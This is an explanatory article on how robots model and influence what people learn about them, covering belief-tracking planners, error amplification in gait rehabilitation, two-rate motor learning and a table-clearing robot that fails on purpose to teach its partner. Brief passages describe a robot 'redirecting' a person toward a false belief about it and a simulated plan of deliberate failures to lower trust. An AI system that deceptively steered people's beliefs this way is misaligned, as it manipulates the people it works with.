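# How robots model and steer what people learn about them

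## A person's understanding of a robot as a changing state

People who work with a robot form an idea of how it moves, what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, and they revise that idea with experience. Some researchers in human-robot interaction represent this changing idea as a variable in the robot's planning software, alongside physical variables such as the position of an arm or a car. The robot can then choose actions partly for what the person will learn from them. It can help the person learn faster, hold back their learning, or steer them towards a conclusion that suits its task.

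Suppose someone is steering a robot arm for the first time, unaware that a slightly defective motor makes it always lag to one side. The operator aims straight at the target, sees the arm drift, and corrects it. After a while, the operator routinely pushes a little against the drift. The operator's estimate of the lag has changed, though the arm is the same as before. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) used an arm like this as a test case, and its formulation is general enough to cover most of the field.

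### Internal model, learning rule, action model

The operator's estimate of the lag is an example of an internal model, which is what a person currently believes about the robot's dynamics, abilities or aims. Researchers write it as a variable that changes over time. Tian and colleagues use a list of numbers, θ_H, which can hold physical properties such as the lag or, in other tasks, the goal the person has in mind. Others use a single number. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) used a trust score from 1 to 7 for a person who clears a table with a robot. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) built a controller for a car that merges into a human driver's lane, with a value between 0 and 1 for how far the driver expects the car to give way.

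A learning rule is a function that takes a person's current internal model and a new observation and gives their next internal model. Tian and colleagues call it f_L and don't assume a particular form for it, since people may reason roughly like Bayesian statisticians, follow an error signal, or miss part of what is in front of them. The learning rate is how much one observation changes the internal model. When a person can only learn a lesson completely or not at all, the learning rate is the probability that one experience teaches it. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) sets that probability at 0.9 for a table-clearing task, because the experimenters expected most participants to learn the right response after seeing the outcome of their actions.

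Beliefs matter to a robot only through what people do, so the formulation also needs an action model, an assumed link from internal model to behaviour. The usual choice makes better-looking actions more likely:

P(u | x; θ_H) ∝ exp Q(x, u; θ_H)

Here x is the physical situation, u is the person's action, and Q is the total reward the person expects from taking that action and acting well afterwards, according to their current internal model. An operator who thinks the lag is 0 will mostly push straight ahead, and one who has learned about it will mostly push against it, though both will sometimes make mistakes. Assuming that people choose actions this way is a strong assumption. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a steady bias, such as looking only a moment ahead, a learning rule fitted to their actions will adjust to compensate, and the robot may then influence them in unintended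 ways.

The pieces form a loop. The robot acts, in this case by adding its own push to the operator's command, and the operator sees where the arm goes. The learning rule turns that observation into a revised internal model, the action model turns the revised model into the operator's next command, and the robot acts again. The robot directly controls only the first step, so control engineers call the system underactuated. A person is not another actuator, as Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) put it in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, so the robot can only estimate how the person decides and predict what he or she will do.

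### Planning when part of the state is in someone's head

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a planning problem defined by states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is after each action) and rewards. "Markov" means the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and a solution is a policy with the highest total reward on average.

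For a robot arm on its own, the state would be something like positions and speeds. Tian and colleagues expand it to the pair (x, θ_H), where x is the physical situation and θ_H is the person's internal model of the robot. The transition probabilities therefore include the person's learning rule as well as the physics, averaged over the commands the person might give. If a better-informed person leads to more reward later, a policy that informs them early will score higher, so solving the MDP will tend to produce a robot that teaches without being explicitly programmed to.

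The robot can measure where the arm is but not what the operator thinks. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, give two reasons why the robot can't reliably infer this from the operator's actions. First, different intentions can produce the same action. If one bottle is ahead to the left and another ahead to the right, an operator who drives the arm straight forward could be going for either. Second, joystick input is noisy, because people overshoot or push the wrong way.

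In Mun and colleagues' model, a driver's belief about the car changes slowly and shapes a strategy that changes faster, and only the strategy shows in the driving. They had no record of what their 30 participants actually believed, so they reconstructed those beliefs afterwards from the driving data, using the same structural assumptions they had built into the controller. The small errors they report for real drivers therefore partly reflect the model's agreement with its own assumptions.

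A mixed-observability MDP, or MOMDP, is an MDP in which the planner sees part of the state and has to infer the rest. *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, by Ong, Png and colleagues, introduced the model in 2010 for robots with incomplete sensors. Its simplest example is a robot with a compass but no GPS, which can measure its heading exactly but can only estimate its position roughly. Treating the visible part of the state as known reduces computation. An underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations has 12,500 possible states, and a planner that is unsure of all three has to track probabilities over all of those states. If depth and orientation are known, it only has to track probabilities over the 100 positions. When a robot works with a person, the physical scene is the visible part of the state and the person's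 internal model of the robot is the hidden part.

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over what it cannot see in the person. It is distinct from the person's internal model, which in this example is the operator's view of the arm. The robot revises its belief in two steps, first allowing for what the person may just have learned and then weighing what the person did. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the operator knows about the lag, and an operator who doesn't know has a 0.2 probability of learning about it from one observation. After one observation, the probability that the operator knows is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The operator then pushes against the drift. If informed operators do that 80% of the time and uninformed ones 20% of the time, the probability rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 86%.

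Problems of this kind can rarely be solved exactly in practice. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) shows that several earlier methods are simplifications of the same MOMDP. One treats the hidden part of the state as visible, which turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP. Another plans on a single best guess and assumes that all uncertainty will clear up at the next step. This greatly reduces computation, but it gives the robot no reason to act to gather information, because the robot expects to learn the answer anyway.

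### Static models, and robots that only keep up

A static human model assumes that a person always responds to the same robot action in the same way. Many such models come from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower chooses the best response, so an autonomous car modeled as the leader can predict that a driver will brake if it merges. The car will predict the same braking on the thirtieth merge as on the first.

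Sagheb and colleagues use the word "static" more strictly than most. They separate a person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, from the rules by which the person changes strategy. They count a model as static if those rules never change in it, even when the strategy does. By that standard, a model of a learner with a fixed learning rate is still partly static.

Chen and colleagues compared a robot that treats a person's trust as fixed with one that treats it as hidden and changing. The robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass, and the person may step in and take any object it reaches for. The first version assumed that the person's trust in it to handle each object never changes, and it went for the wine glass first because the glass carried the highest reward. The second began with the bottles, where failure carried no penalty. Among 201 online participants,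 people took over the glass 31% less often with the second version. Among 20 people who worked with a real arm, the reduction was 71%, though that figure is rough because each group had only ten people. The changing-trust model had fitted earlier participants' choices only slightly better than the fixed one (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but that small gain was enough to reverse the order of the plan.

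A robot can also track a person's changes without planning to cause them. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a cooking robot for partners who switch recipes halfway. The robot keeps several candidate subsets of the partner's past actions and compares each with known ways of making a dish. If a partner who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate and no subset fits a single recipe anymore, the robot infers that the partner has switched recipes and works out which earlier steps still count.

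The robot also acts to find out more. It does the steps that many recipes share, and because nobody can repeat a step, its partner is left with the ones that reveal the recipe. This affects what the partner does next, but the robot has no rule for how its own actions would change which dish the partner wants, so it cannot plan for that change. In the case of the arm, a tracking robot would notice that the operator had learned half the lag and would reduce its help to match, but it would not choose a push based on what the operator would learn from it.

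### A learner with one number

The smallest example that shows planned influence has one number in it. Let the true lag be 1 and let the operator start out believing it is 0. Each observation closes 20% of the gap between what the operator believes and what he or she sees:

new belief = old belief + 0.2 × (observed lag − old belief)

The robot can change the observed lag because its own push adds to the drift or cancels some of it. The table shows the operator's belief over three observations of the true lag, three of a lag the robot has increased to 2, and three of a lag it has reduced to 0.5.

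| Observed lag | Start | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.488 |
| 2 (exaggerated) | 0 | 0.400 | 0.720 | 0.976 |
| 0.5 (muted) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.244 |

A robot speeds up learning when it chooses actions that bring the operator's internal model closer to the truth than the same number of undistorted observations would. The exaggerated run does this, since an operator who saw only the true lag would need seventeen observations to reach 0.976. Muted observations slow learning down, so the operator needs seventeen of them to reach 0.488, which would take only three observations of the true lag. Tian and colleagues' robot arm also began by exaggerating its flaw when it taught real operators.

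The robot has to stop exaggerating in time, because a fourth observation of 2 would carry the belief to 1.18, past the true value. The right moment to stop depends on the learning rate, which the robot may have wrong. Exaggeration also relies on the operator attributing all of the drift to the arm. Tian and colleagues assume this, since the person in their model plans as if the robot contributed no push of its own. An operator who suspected the robot of adding to the drift would presumably discount it.

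The update itself is not a toy. With a rate of 0.25 in place of 0.2, it is the moving average that Mun and colleagues use for a driver's belief about whether the car will yield. It is also a special case of a standard equation in research on how people recalibrate their movements, which Liddy, O'Bryan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, But Not Autonomous*, write as

x(n+1) = A·x(n) + b·e(n)

where x is the learner's current estimate, e is the error just experienced, b is the sensitivity to that error and A is the share of the old estimate that survives to the next trial. The one-number learner has b = 0.2 and A = 1, so it forgets nothing. If A were 0.95, the belief would level off at 0.8 however long the operator practised. Nor is b a fixed trait. In Liddy and colleagues' reaching experiments it was higher when people had a second, visual task to attend to. Reaching for a target is not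 the same as forming a view of a robot, of course, and the numbers carry over only by analogy.

A constant 20% is also a simplification because it ignores the size of the error. *Perturbation Variability Does Not Influence Implicit Sensorimotor Adaptation* uses a version of the equation in which sensitivity depends on that size. If the operator closed only 10% of the gap after an error of 2, the first exaggerated observation would move them by 0.2, no further than the true one.

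Redirecting means steering the person's belief towards a value the robot prefers because the person's behaviour under that belief earns the robot more reward. Suppose the robot goes on showing a lag of 0.5. The operator's belief climbs towards 0.5 and stays there, so the operator is learning a value other than the true one, even though the first three observations looked like slow learning. Tian and colleagues' teaching robot loses reward in proportion to the squared distance between the person's internal model and the truth, and a redirecting robot can use the same formula with its preferred value in place of the truth.

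A robot may do better when a person trusts it less. Chen and colleagues also computed a plan for a robot that would drop the wine glass nine times out of ten. If the person seemed to trust it, the robot failed on purpose with the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. They ran this plan only in simulation, where the person became rightly wary about the glass because of failures with bottles that the robot could have lifted.

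## Speeding up adaptation to a robot's forces

Rehabilitation engineers at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether a robot could speed up learning by briefly exaggerating the force people had to learn to counter. Volunteers walked on a treadmill while a robot pushed on one leg during each forward swing. At first the push threw the foot off its usual path, but with practice the walkers learned to anticipate it and push back. Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2004), in *Accelerating motor adaptation by influencing neural computations*, showed that a stronger push on the first step helped them adapt sooner. Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2005), in *Robot-enhanced motor learning*, then fitted a learning rule to each walker and used it to set the extra force, an early and unusually clear case of a robot choosing an action for its effect on a learner.

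The internal model in these experiments is the nervous system's prediction of the force on the walker's next step. This prediction is much narrower than a belief about a robot's abilities or goals, and walkers may not be able to put it into words. It is also easier to study, because the robot can measure the leg's error on every step.

### An equation for each walker

The robot's force was proportional to the speed of the leg, which engineers call a viscous force field. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, used an upward force of this kind with a peak of about 6% of body weight, enough to disturb people's steps without making them stumble. They also explained the learning rule behind the fitted equation. Let e(i) be the error in foot height on step i, F(i) the robot's force and u(i) the force from the walker's muscles. From one step to the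 next, the muscle force changes by

u(i+1) = f·u(i) − g·e(i)

where f is the share of the old muscle force that carries over and g is the strength of the correction. The leg acts like a spring of stiffness K, so the error is the net force divided by K:

e(i) = [F(i) + u(i)] / K

Substituting this into the first equation removes the muscle force, which the robot can't measure directly, and leaves

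e(i+1) = a₀·e(i) + b₁·F(i) + b₀·F(i+1)

with a₀ = f − g/K, b₁ = −f/K and b₀ = 1/K. A linear regression on the recorded forces and step heights gives the three coefficients.

Ten people who walked in such a field had average values of f = 0.76, g = 0.80 N/cm and K = 3.0 N/cm. That makes a₀ about 0.49, so each step closes about half of the gap between the walker's current response and the final one. The rule has the same form as the one-number learner with forgetting. Because 24% of the muscle force fades between steps, the walker ends up opposing only 53% of the robot's force, and the foot stays slightly too high.

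Adapting incompletely may be a reasonable compromise between error and effort. In *Motor adaptation as a greedy optimization of error and effort*, Emken, Benítez Iglesias and colleagues showed that the same equation results if the nervous system minimizes a weighted sum of the two, looking only one step ahead. They then tested the equation by exposing walkers to the force repeatedly and by changing its strength, and it still described the errors adequately.

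### How hard to push on the first step

Suppose the robot will apply a constant force F but can choose a different force, F′, for the first step. The walker isn't expecting anything, so the muscles start with u = 0 and the foot rises by F′/K. By the muscle rule, the walker's counterforce on the second step is then

(g/K)·F′

With enough practice under the ordinary force, the counterforce would settle at

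(g/K)·F / (1 − a₀)

The robot wants the first to equal the second, so that the walker reaches the final level after a single step. This requires

F′ = F / (1 − a₀)

For the average walker above, F′ is 1.97F, about twice the ordinary force. The table shows this model's predicted counterforce as a share of F if the robot goes back to F from the second step on.

| Step | First push of F | First push of 1.97F |
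|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The right push depends heavily on how fast the person learns. In the 2004 experiment, walkers adapted to the ordinary force with an average time constant of 3.4 steps, so the remaining error fell to about 37% of its starting value in that time. This corresponds to an a₀ of about 0.75 and a first push of almost 4F. If the robot gave that push to the faster walker in the table, that walker would respond on the second step with slightly more than F, about twice the final level, and the foot would come down too low. The standard deviation of the correction strength g among the ten walkers was as large as its mean, which was a good reason to fit the model to each person.

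### A gain smaller than predicted

In the 2004 experiment, the robot switched the force on for 75 steps and then off for 75 steps, four times. Strengthening the force on only the first step of each exposure reduced the time constant from 3.4 steps to 2. In the 2005 study, with the amplification fitted to each person, walkers learned to predict the force in about 26% less time. The model had predicted a larger gain. Emken and Reinkensmeyer thought the gain fell short probably because the learning parameters changed during the experiment, while the calculation treats them as constant.

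Later research gives some reasons to expect such changes. Gonzalez Castro, Hadjiosif and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Consistency Determines the Rate of Motor Adaptation*, found that people learn faster when their surroundings are more consistent. A force that doubles for one step and then drops back is less consistent than a steady one, so the amplification may lower the learning rate it relies on. The gain would also be smaller than expected if people correct a smaller share of large errors, as in the earlier example of the lagging arm.

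Researchers also disagree about whether walkers learn this task at all. Cajigas, Koenig and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted when a robot disturbed their step length but not when it disturbed their step height. Emken and colleagues did see signs of learning in step height. When the robot unexpectedly removed the upward force, people's steps were off in a way that showed they had been expecting it. The general method doesn't depend on which finding is right, but the 26% figure may not apply to other movements.

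### A fast process and a slow one

A single learning process has trouble explaining why people relearn a movement faster after they have apparently unlearned it. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, proposed that two processes learn from the same error. One learns quickly and forgets quickly, and the other learns slowly and retains most of what it learns. With the parameters that best fitted their data, the two learning rules are

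fast: x_f(n+1) = 0.59·x_f(n) + 0.21·e(n)

slow: x_s(n+1) = 0.992·x_s(n) + 0.02·e(n)

The person's total adaptation is x = x_f + x_s, the sum of a fast and a slow process, and the error is the difference between the force the robot applies and the force the person is prepared for. From one trial to the next, the fast process loses 41% of its adaptation and the slow one loses 0.8%. The estimates for the fast process are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.43 to 0.76 for retention and 0.10 to 0.35 for the learning rate.

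To test the model, Smith and colleagues had 14 people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets 10 cm away while the robot pushed the hand sideways. Each person made 130 reaches towards the body under one force and then 15 under the opposite force, enough to cancel the visible effect of the first. For the next 95 reaches, the robot confined the hand to a straight channel and measured how hard the person pushed against its sides. The channel kept sideways errors below 0.6 mm, so people had almost no error to learn from, and any change in their pushing came from what they remembered.

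The table shows what the two equations predict for this sequence, with the first force set at 1 and the opposite force at −1. It leaves out the occasional test reaches in the channel during training.

| Point in the experiment | Slow | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 130 reaches, first force | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| After 15 reaches, opposite force | 0.24 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| After 1 reach in the channel | 0.24 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
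| After 3 | 0.23 | −0.09 | 0.14 |
| After 10 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| After 50 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| After 90 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

By the end of the first stage, the slow process accounts for most of the learning. The opposite force reverses the fast process within a few reaches but only partly erodes the slow one, so the two nearly cancel and the person seems to have unlearned the first force. In the channel, the fast process decays almost to nothing within ten reaches. The slow process still retains learning from the first stage, so the person begins pushing against the first force even though it is no longer there, an effect called spontaneous recovery.

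The participants did the same. Their push in the original direction came back over the first 10 to 20 reaches in the channel, then slowly faded. A one-rate learner can't produce this recovery. When the error is zero, its learning rule reduces to x(n+1) = A·x(n), with A between 0 and 1, so what it has learned shrinks towards zero without changing sign. A learner that enters the channel at −0.19 stays negative, and one that enters at zero stays at zero.

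Smith and colleagues also considered a rival model with two processes, one that increases a response and one that decreases it. If one process decays more slowly than the other, this model can also produce a rebound, but always in the same direction. Seven participants had learned a clockwise force first and seven a counterclockwise one, and both groups rebounded towards the force they had learned first.

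The model also accounts for the faster relearning. When the first force returns, the slow process is already partly adapted to it, even if the person's movements look the same as before training. Two people who behave identically at one moment may therefore respond differently to the same push, and a robot that tracks only their latest movements would miss the difference.

This gives another possible reason for the modest gain on the treadmill. In the fitted model, doubling the first force doubles adaptation on the second trial, from 0.23 to 0.46. But most of the extra learning goes into the fast process and soon disappears. By the fifth trial, adaptation is 0.40 with the stronger push and 0.38 without it. These numbers come from reaching rather than walking, so they only illustrate how one strong push could produce a quick improvement without much lasting learning.

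Researchers still use the two-rate model. Foray, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation*, fitted it to data from three groups who trained with different amounts of random variation in the force. The model assumes that only the error on each trial matters, but they found that the variation also affected particular parts of the learning process. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* (2020) concludes that two processes are too few for learning over days or years.

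### Amplifying errors or guiding the movement

Most rehabilitation robots guide the limb towards the right movement (haptic guidance) rather than amplifying errors. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) found that researchers had worked mostly on various kinds of assistance. It also warned that some forms of robotic control might lead to less recovery than comparable training without a robot.

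One danger is that people come to rely on the help. Emken and colleagues used their learning equation to design a robot that avoids this. On each step, it chooses the assisting force R that minimizes

½·(error)² + ½·λ·R²

where λ sets the cost of helping. The solution makes the robot's help fade by a factor of f/(λK² + 1) per step, apart from what it adds in response to errors. With the average walker's values and λ = 0.1, the robot carries over 40% of its previous help while the walker carries over 76% of the muscle force. The help has to fade faster than the walker's own effort, or the robot takes over the work and the person doesn't learn to do it.

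In tests with ten healthy people, this robot prevented large errors while they learned to walk against an upward push. It kept helping a little because of ordinary variation from step to step, so the researchers made it ignore errors within the person's normal range, which allowed its help to fade to zero.

The better approach seems to depend on the learner. *The interplay between haptic guidance and personality traits in robotic-assisted motor learning* (2025) cites evidence that guidance helps people who start out less skilled or are early in stroke rehabilitation. More skilled people may benefit from harder training, such as training that amplifies their errors. There is still no good method for choosing the right training for an individual.

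Beginners already make many errors, and amplification adds to them. In *Effect of Error Augmentation on Brain Activation and Motor Learning* (2017), people learned to coordinate their legs to trace a complicated figure. Those who trained with amplified errors made larger errors in the first trials than those who trained with random pushes or none. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, Marchal-Crespo, Tsangaridis and colleagues (2019) point out that large errors can also discourage people and, in walking, can cause a fall.

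A robot can be more selective about which errors it amplifies. Aghamohammadi, Bittmann and colleagues (2023), in *Error Fields*, built a robot that amplifies a person's likely errors more than unusual ones. They tested it on 22 people learning to move with distorted visual feedback. Training with the robot reduced errors by 264% more than in the controls, or about 3.6 times as much. The effect is large, but the sample was small and included only healthy people.

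The task matters too. *Haptic feedback in violin education* (2026) summarizes earlier research and reports that training in which people feel forces from a device tends to work better than training without it, though the benefits are less consistent for simple tasks and for people who are already proficient. Help can also remove something the person needs to feel. In *Towards functional robotic training*, Özen, Buetler and Marchal-Crespo (2022) found that people learned a dynamic task better when the robot let them feel the forces of the object they were handling, and worse when it supported the weight of their arm.

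*A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* (2026) recommends assistance to make movement possible, and carefully designed disturbances or amplified errors to promote motor learning. This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence doesn't support so strict a division, because guidance also improves learning in some people.

### After the robot stops

A person may perform better while the robot is running without having learned more, so researchers use retention tests, in which people repeat the task later without the robot's help. *Haptic feedback in violin education* reports that haptic assistance reduced spatial errors in these tests, compared with unguided practice, for tasks such as following a path or tracing a line. *Haptic Connection to a Partner Enhances Motor Learning Retention in Older Adults* (2026) found better retention when people practised while physically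 connected to a partner, so useful forces may sometimes come from another learner rather than a program.

Results from stroke patients are less encouraging about whether the robot itself helps. *Robot-assisted movement training for the stroke-impaired arm* (Kahn, Lum and colleagues, 2006) reviews a trial in which 19 people, on average more than six years after a stroke, practised reaching in 24 sessions over eight weeks. A robot assisted ten of them, and the other nine practised without it. Both groups became faster and got better at everyday tasks such as zipping a jacket, with no significant difference between them. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 30% difference in reaching speed, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

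In an earlier trial of another robot, MIT-Manus, patients who trained with it still had less impairment than a control group three years later. They had trained with the robot for four or five hours a week, compared with one hour for the controls, so the extra practice could explain the difference. A third trial, with 27 people, gave both groups therapy of the same duration. By the end, the robot group had improved more on the Fugl-Meyer score, a standard measure of movement impairment, but six months later the two groups no longer differed on it. The robot group kept an advantage in looking after themselves and moving between places such as a bed and a chair.

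## A table-clearing robot that fails on purpose

Walkers on the treadmill adapted to a force over many steps. Someone working with a robot arm may instead have to learn a single fact, such as that the arm can't lift a full bottle, and may learn it all at once or not at all. Nikolaidis, Nath, Procaccia and Srinivasa modelled this kind of learning in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their robot sometimes attempts a task it expects to fail, because a person who has seen the failure will know how to help next time.

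In the task, a person and a robot arm clear two bottles and some cups from a table, then do it again. The person can put the cups in a blue bin, move the bins or empty a bottle. The robot can pick up bottles and carry them to a red bin, or stay idle. The person starts out unaware of two problems. The robot has no information about where a nearby green bin is, so when it reaches for a bottle it may hit that bin and push the blue one off the table. It also can't lift the farther bottle while there is water in it, because at full stretch the weight would require too much torque (turning force) from the motors and the control software would stop the arm.

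### Two payoff tables

The person's internal model here is a payoff table, which gives the number of objects the team will get into the bins for each pair of actions. The robot has the true table, and the person starts with one that may be wrong. These are the true payoffs:

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
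| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A failed attempt at both bottles scores 0 for the whole round, even if the person has moved the bin out of the way.

The robot acts first, and the person chooses the best response according to their own payoff table, like the follower in a Stackelberg game. A newcomer has no reason to move a bin or empty a bottle, so in the model they at first respond to every robot action by clearing the cups. The robot therefore starts in the left-hand column, where its best action is to idle.

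In the model, each time the robot acts, the person learns that action's whole row with probability α and otherwise learns nothing. The other rows stay the same. Someone who sees the blue bin fall may learn to move it, but still won't know how heavy the far bottle is. The researchers call this partial adaptation. In their earlier work, a person who adapted switched entirely to the robot's way of doing the task.

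In this action model, people always choose the reply that looks best to them, so a person who has learned a row never makes a mistake on it. This is stricter than the usual model, in which better-looking actions are only more likely.

### What the robot knows about the lesson

The paper works out three versions of the model, which differ in when people learn and how the robot finds out whether they did. In the first, the person can learn a row as soon as the robot starts to move, in time to change the reply, and the robot can tell from that round's payoff whether the person learned. In the second, people learn only from the outcome, after they have replied, and the robot finds out before the next round, perhaps by asking them or reading their faces. In the third and hardest version, people also learn from the outcome, but the robot has to repeat the action and watch the reply to find out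 whether they learned.

For this hardest version, the planner gives each robot action one of three values:

- 0 means that the robot hasn't tried the action yet, so the person doesn't know its row.
- ψ (the Greek letter psi) means that the robot has tried the action but hasn't seen the right reply since. The person knows the row with probability α.
- 1 means that the robot has seen the right reply, so the person knows the row.

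After a wrong reply, the value stays at ψ. The reply proves that the person hadn't learned the row beforehand, but the person then sees the outcome and again has probability α of learning from it. A value of 1 never changes, because the model doesn't include forgetting.

These values are all the robot needs to remember about the person, so a problem with a hidden state becomes an ordinary MDP. But m actions have 3^m possible combinations of values, which is 27 for the three actions above and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Solving the problem in this form therefore takes time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, though the paper doesn't prove that there is no faster way.

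### Why the expensive lesson comes first

Planning is much easier when the robot can tell whether the person has learned. Lemma 1 covers people who learn before they reply, and Lemma 2 extends the result to people who learn afterwards. Under the best plan, once the person has learned a row, the robot keeps repeating the best row the person knows until the task ends.

This may seem wrong, since a better row could still be waiting. Suppose the person learns from outcomes and already knows a safe row that pays R₂ each round. Another row would pay R₁, which is higher, once the person had learned it, but pays only C₁ until then. There are n rounds left, counting the present one. Trying the better row once costs R₂ − C₁ now and gives a chance α of earning an extra R₁ − R₂ in each later round. It is worth trying if

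α · (R₁ − R₂) · (n − 1) > R₂ − C₁

The left side shrinks with each round, while the right side stays the same. If the nearer bottle is the safe row and α is 0.9, the condition becomes 0.9 · (n − 1) > 3, so switching to both bottles is worthwhile only if at least five rounds are left.

However, a robot with that many rounds left shouldn't have taught the nearer bottle first. If it had attempted both bottles one round earlier, the team would have had an extra round to benefit. The team would also have given up less reward, because the nearer bottle would have earned them 1 rather than 3 while the person didn't yet know about it. The proof generalizes this argument. If the best plan included a switch from a known row to a better unknown one, making the last such switch a round sooner would have earned more, so the plan couldn't have been the best. Nikolaidis and colleagues explain the intuition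 that if an action lowers the reward at first but raises it later, the robot should take it as early as possible, so that there is time to benefit.

The planner now has to look ahead along only one path, where the person has learned nothing so far. It compares m actions in each of T rounds, so its work grows in proportion to m × T. Twenty actions and three rounds require 60 comparisons.

### Three rounds with two bottles

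The researchers set α at 0.9 and the number of rounds at three. If the robot can't observe learning directly, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bottles every round | 0 | 3.60 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Nearer bottle every round | 1 | 2.80 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Idle every round | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With the first plan, the robot fails in round 1 because nobody has emptied the bottle. By round 2 the person has learned with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. By round 3 the person has had two chances to learn, so the probability is 0.99 and the expected payoff is 3.96. The robot gives up two objects in the first round for an expected gain of more than three and a half in the next two combined.

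The paper doesn't report how high α must be for this to be worthwhile, but its payoffs are enough to work it out. The probability that the person has learned by round 3 is 1 − (1 − α)², or 2α − α². The plan's total is therefore

4α + 4(2α − α²) = 12α − 4α²

which equals the 6 from idling when α = (3 − √3)/2, or about 0.63. The total for the nearer bottle, 3 + 6α − 2α², reaches 6 at exactly the same value. Of these three plans, idling is best when α is below 0.63 and attempting both bottles is best above it. Going for the nearer bottle every round is never the best choice, although it looks like a sensible compromise.

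Longer tasks make failure easier to justify. With only two rounds, attempting both bottles can at best tie with idling, and only if everyone learns. With four, an α of about 0.46 is enough to justify the attempt. If the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it can go back to idling when they haven't, which lowers the threshold over three rounds to 0.5. At α = 0.9, though, this information raises the expected total only from 7.56 to 7.60.

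### What sixty people did

The researchers recruited 60 people from a university campus and compared their robot with one that used a model of complete adaptation, in which any lesson teaches the person the whole payoff table with probability α. Each robot worked with some people whose learning it could observe and others whose learning it had to infer. For the first group, the experimenter asked participants after each round what they would do if the robot repeated its action, then entered into the planner whether they had learned.

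Teams with the partial-adaptation robot earned 42% more over the three rounds when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when the robot could observe it. The difference between the two models was statistically significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001). Observing the person's learning made no significant difference, as expected if the information is worth only 0.04 objects.

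The rival robot failed because it assumed that one lesson would teach people everything. Under that assumption, the robot should choose the lesson that sacrifices the least reward, so it went for the nearer bottle in round 1 and for both in rounds 2 and 3. It expected this plan to earn 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if people learn only the row they have seen, the plan earns 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6, less than the robot would get by doing nothing.

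Of the ten people whose learning this robot had to infer, six didn't empty the far bottle in round 2. They had seen the robot reach for the nearer bottle in round 1 and hadn't worked out that the far one was too heavy. The other four did empty it, which helps explain why the real gap was smaller than the 64% that the partial-adaptation model would predict. Two of those four said only that there had been enough time to do it, so they may not have inferred anything about the arm.

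The partial-adaptation model also overestimated learning in the corresponding group. It assumed that 90% of people would have learned to empty the bottle by round 2, but eight of the eleven (73%) had. If α is really 0.73, attempting both bottles is still the right plan, but its advantage over idling falls from about 1.6 objects to 0.6. With so few people, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

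Even 73% may overstate how many people learned from the failure. Three of the eleven had emptied the bottle in round 1, before the robot had failed, again because they had time. If those three are among the eight counted in the 73%, only five of the remaining eight people learned from the failure, or 62.5%, which is just under the threshold at which the plan beats idling. But everyone had learned by round 3, and the payoff in that round was close to the prediction.

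The researchers also ran simulations with randomly generated payoff tables and values of α. They drew 1,000 tables for each task length and ran each one 100 times. The partial-adaptation robot did better over a wide range of lengths, though its advantage shrank in very long tasks, where the simulated people eventually learned the true payoffs under either plan. These results support the planning method across many tasks, but the simulated people learned one row at a time, exactly as that robot assumed, so only the 60 participants provide evidence about how people learn.

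### How far one lesson carries

People probably do learn something about actions they haven't seen. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people how much they trusted a robot to do various tasks, before and after watching it succeed or fail at two of them. Some tasks involved a real robot that picked up household objects or moved around a room, and others involved a simulated self-driving car. Trust changed most for tasks similar to the ones people had watched, but it also changed significantly for dissimilar tasks.

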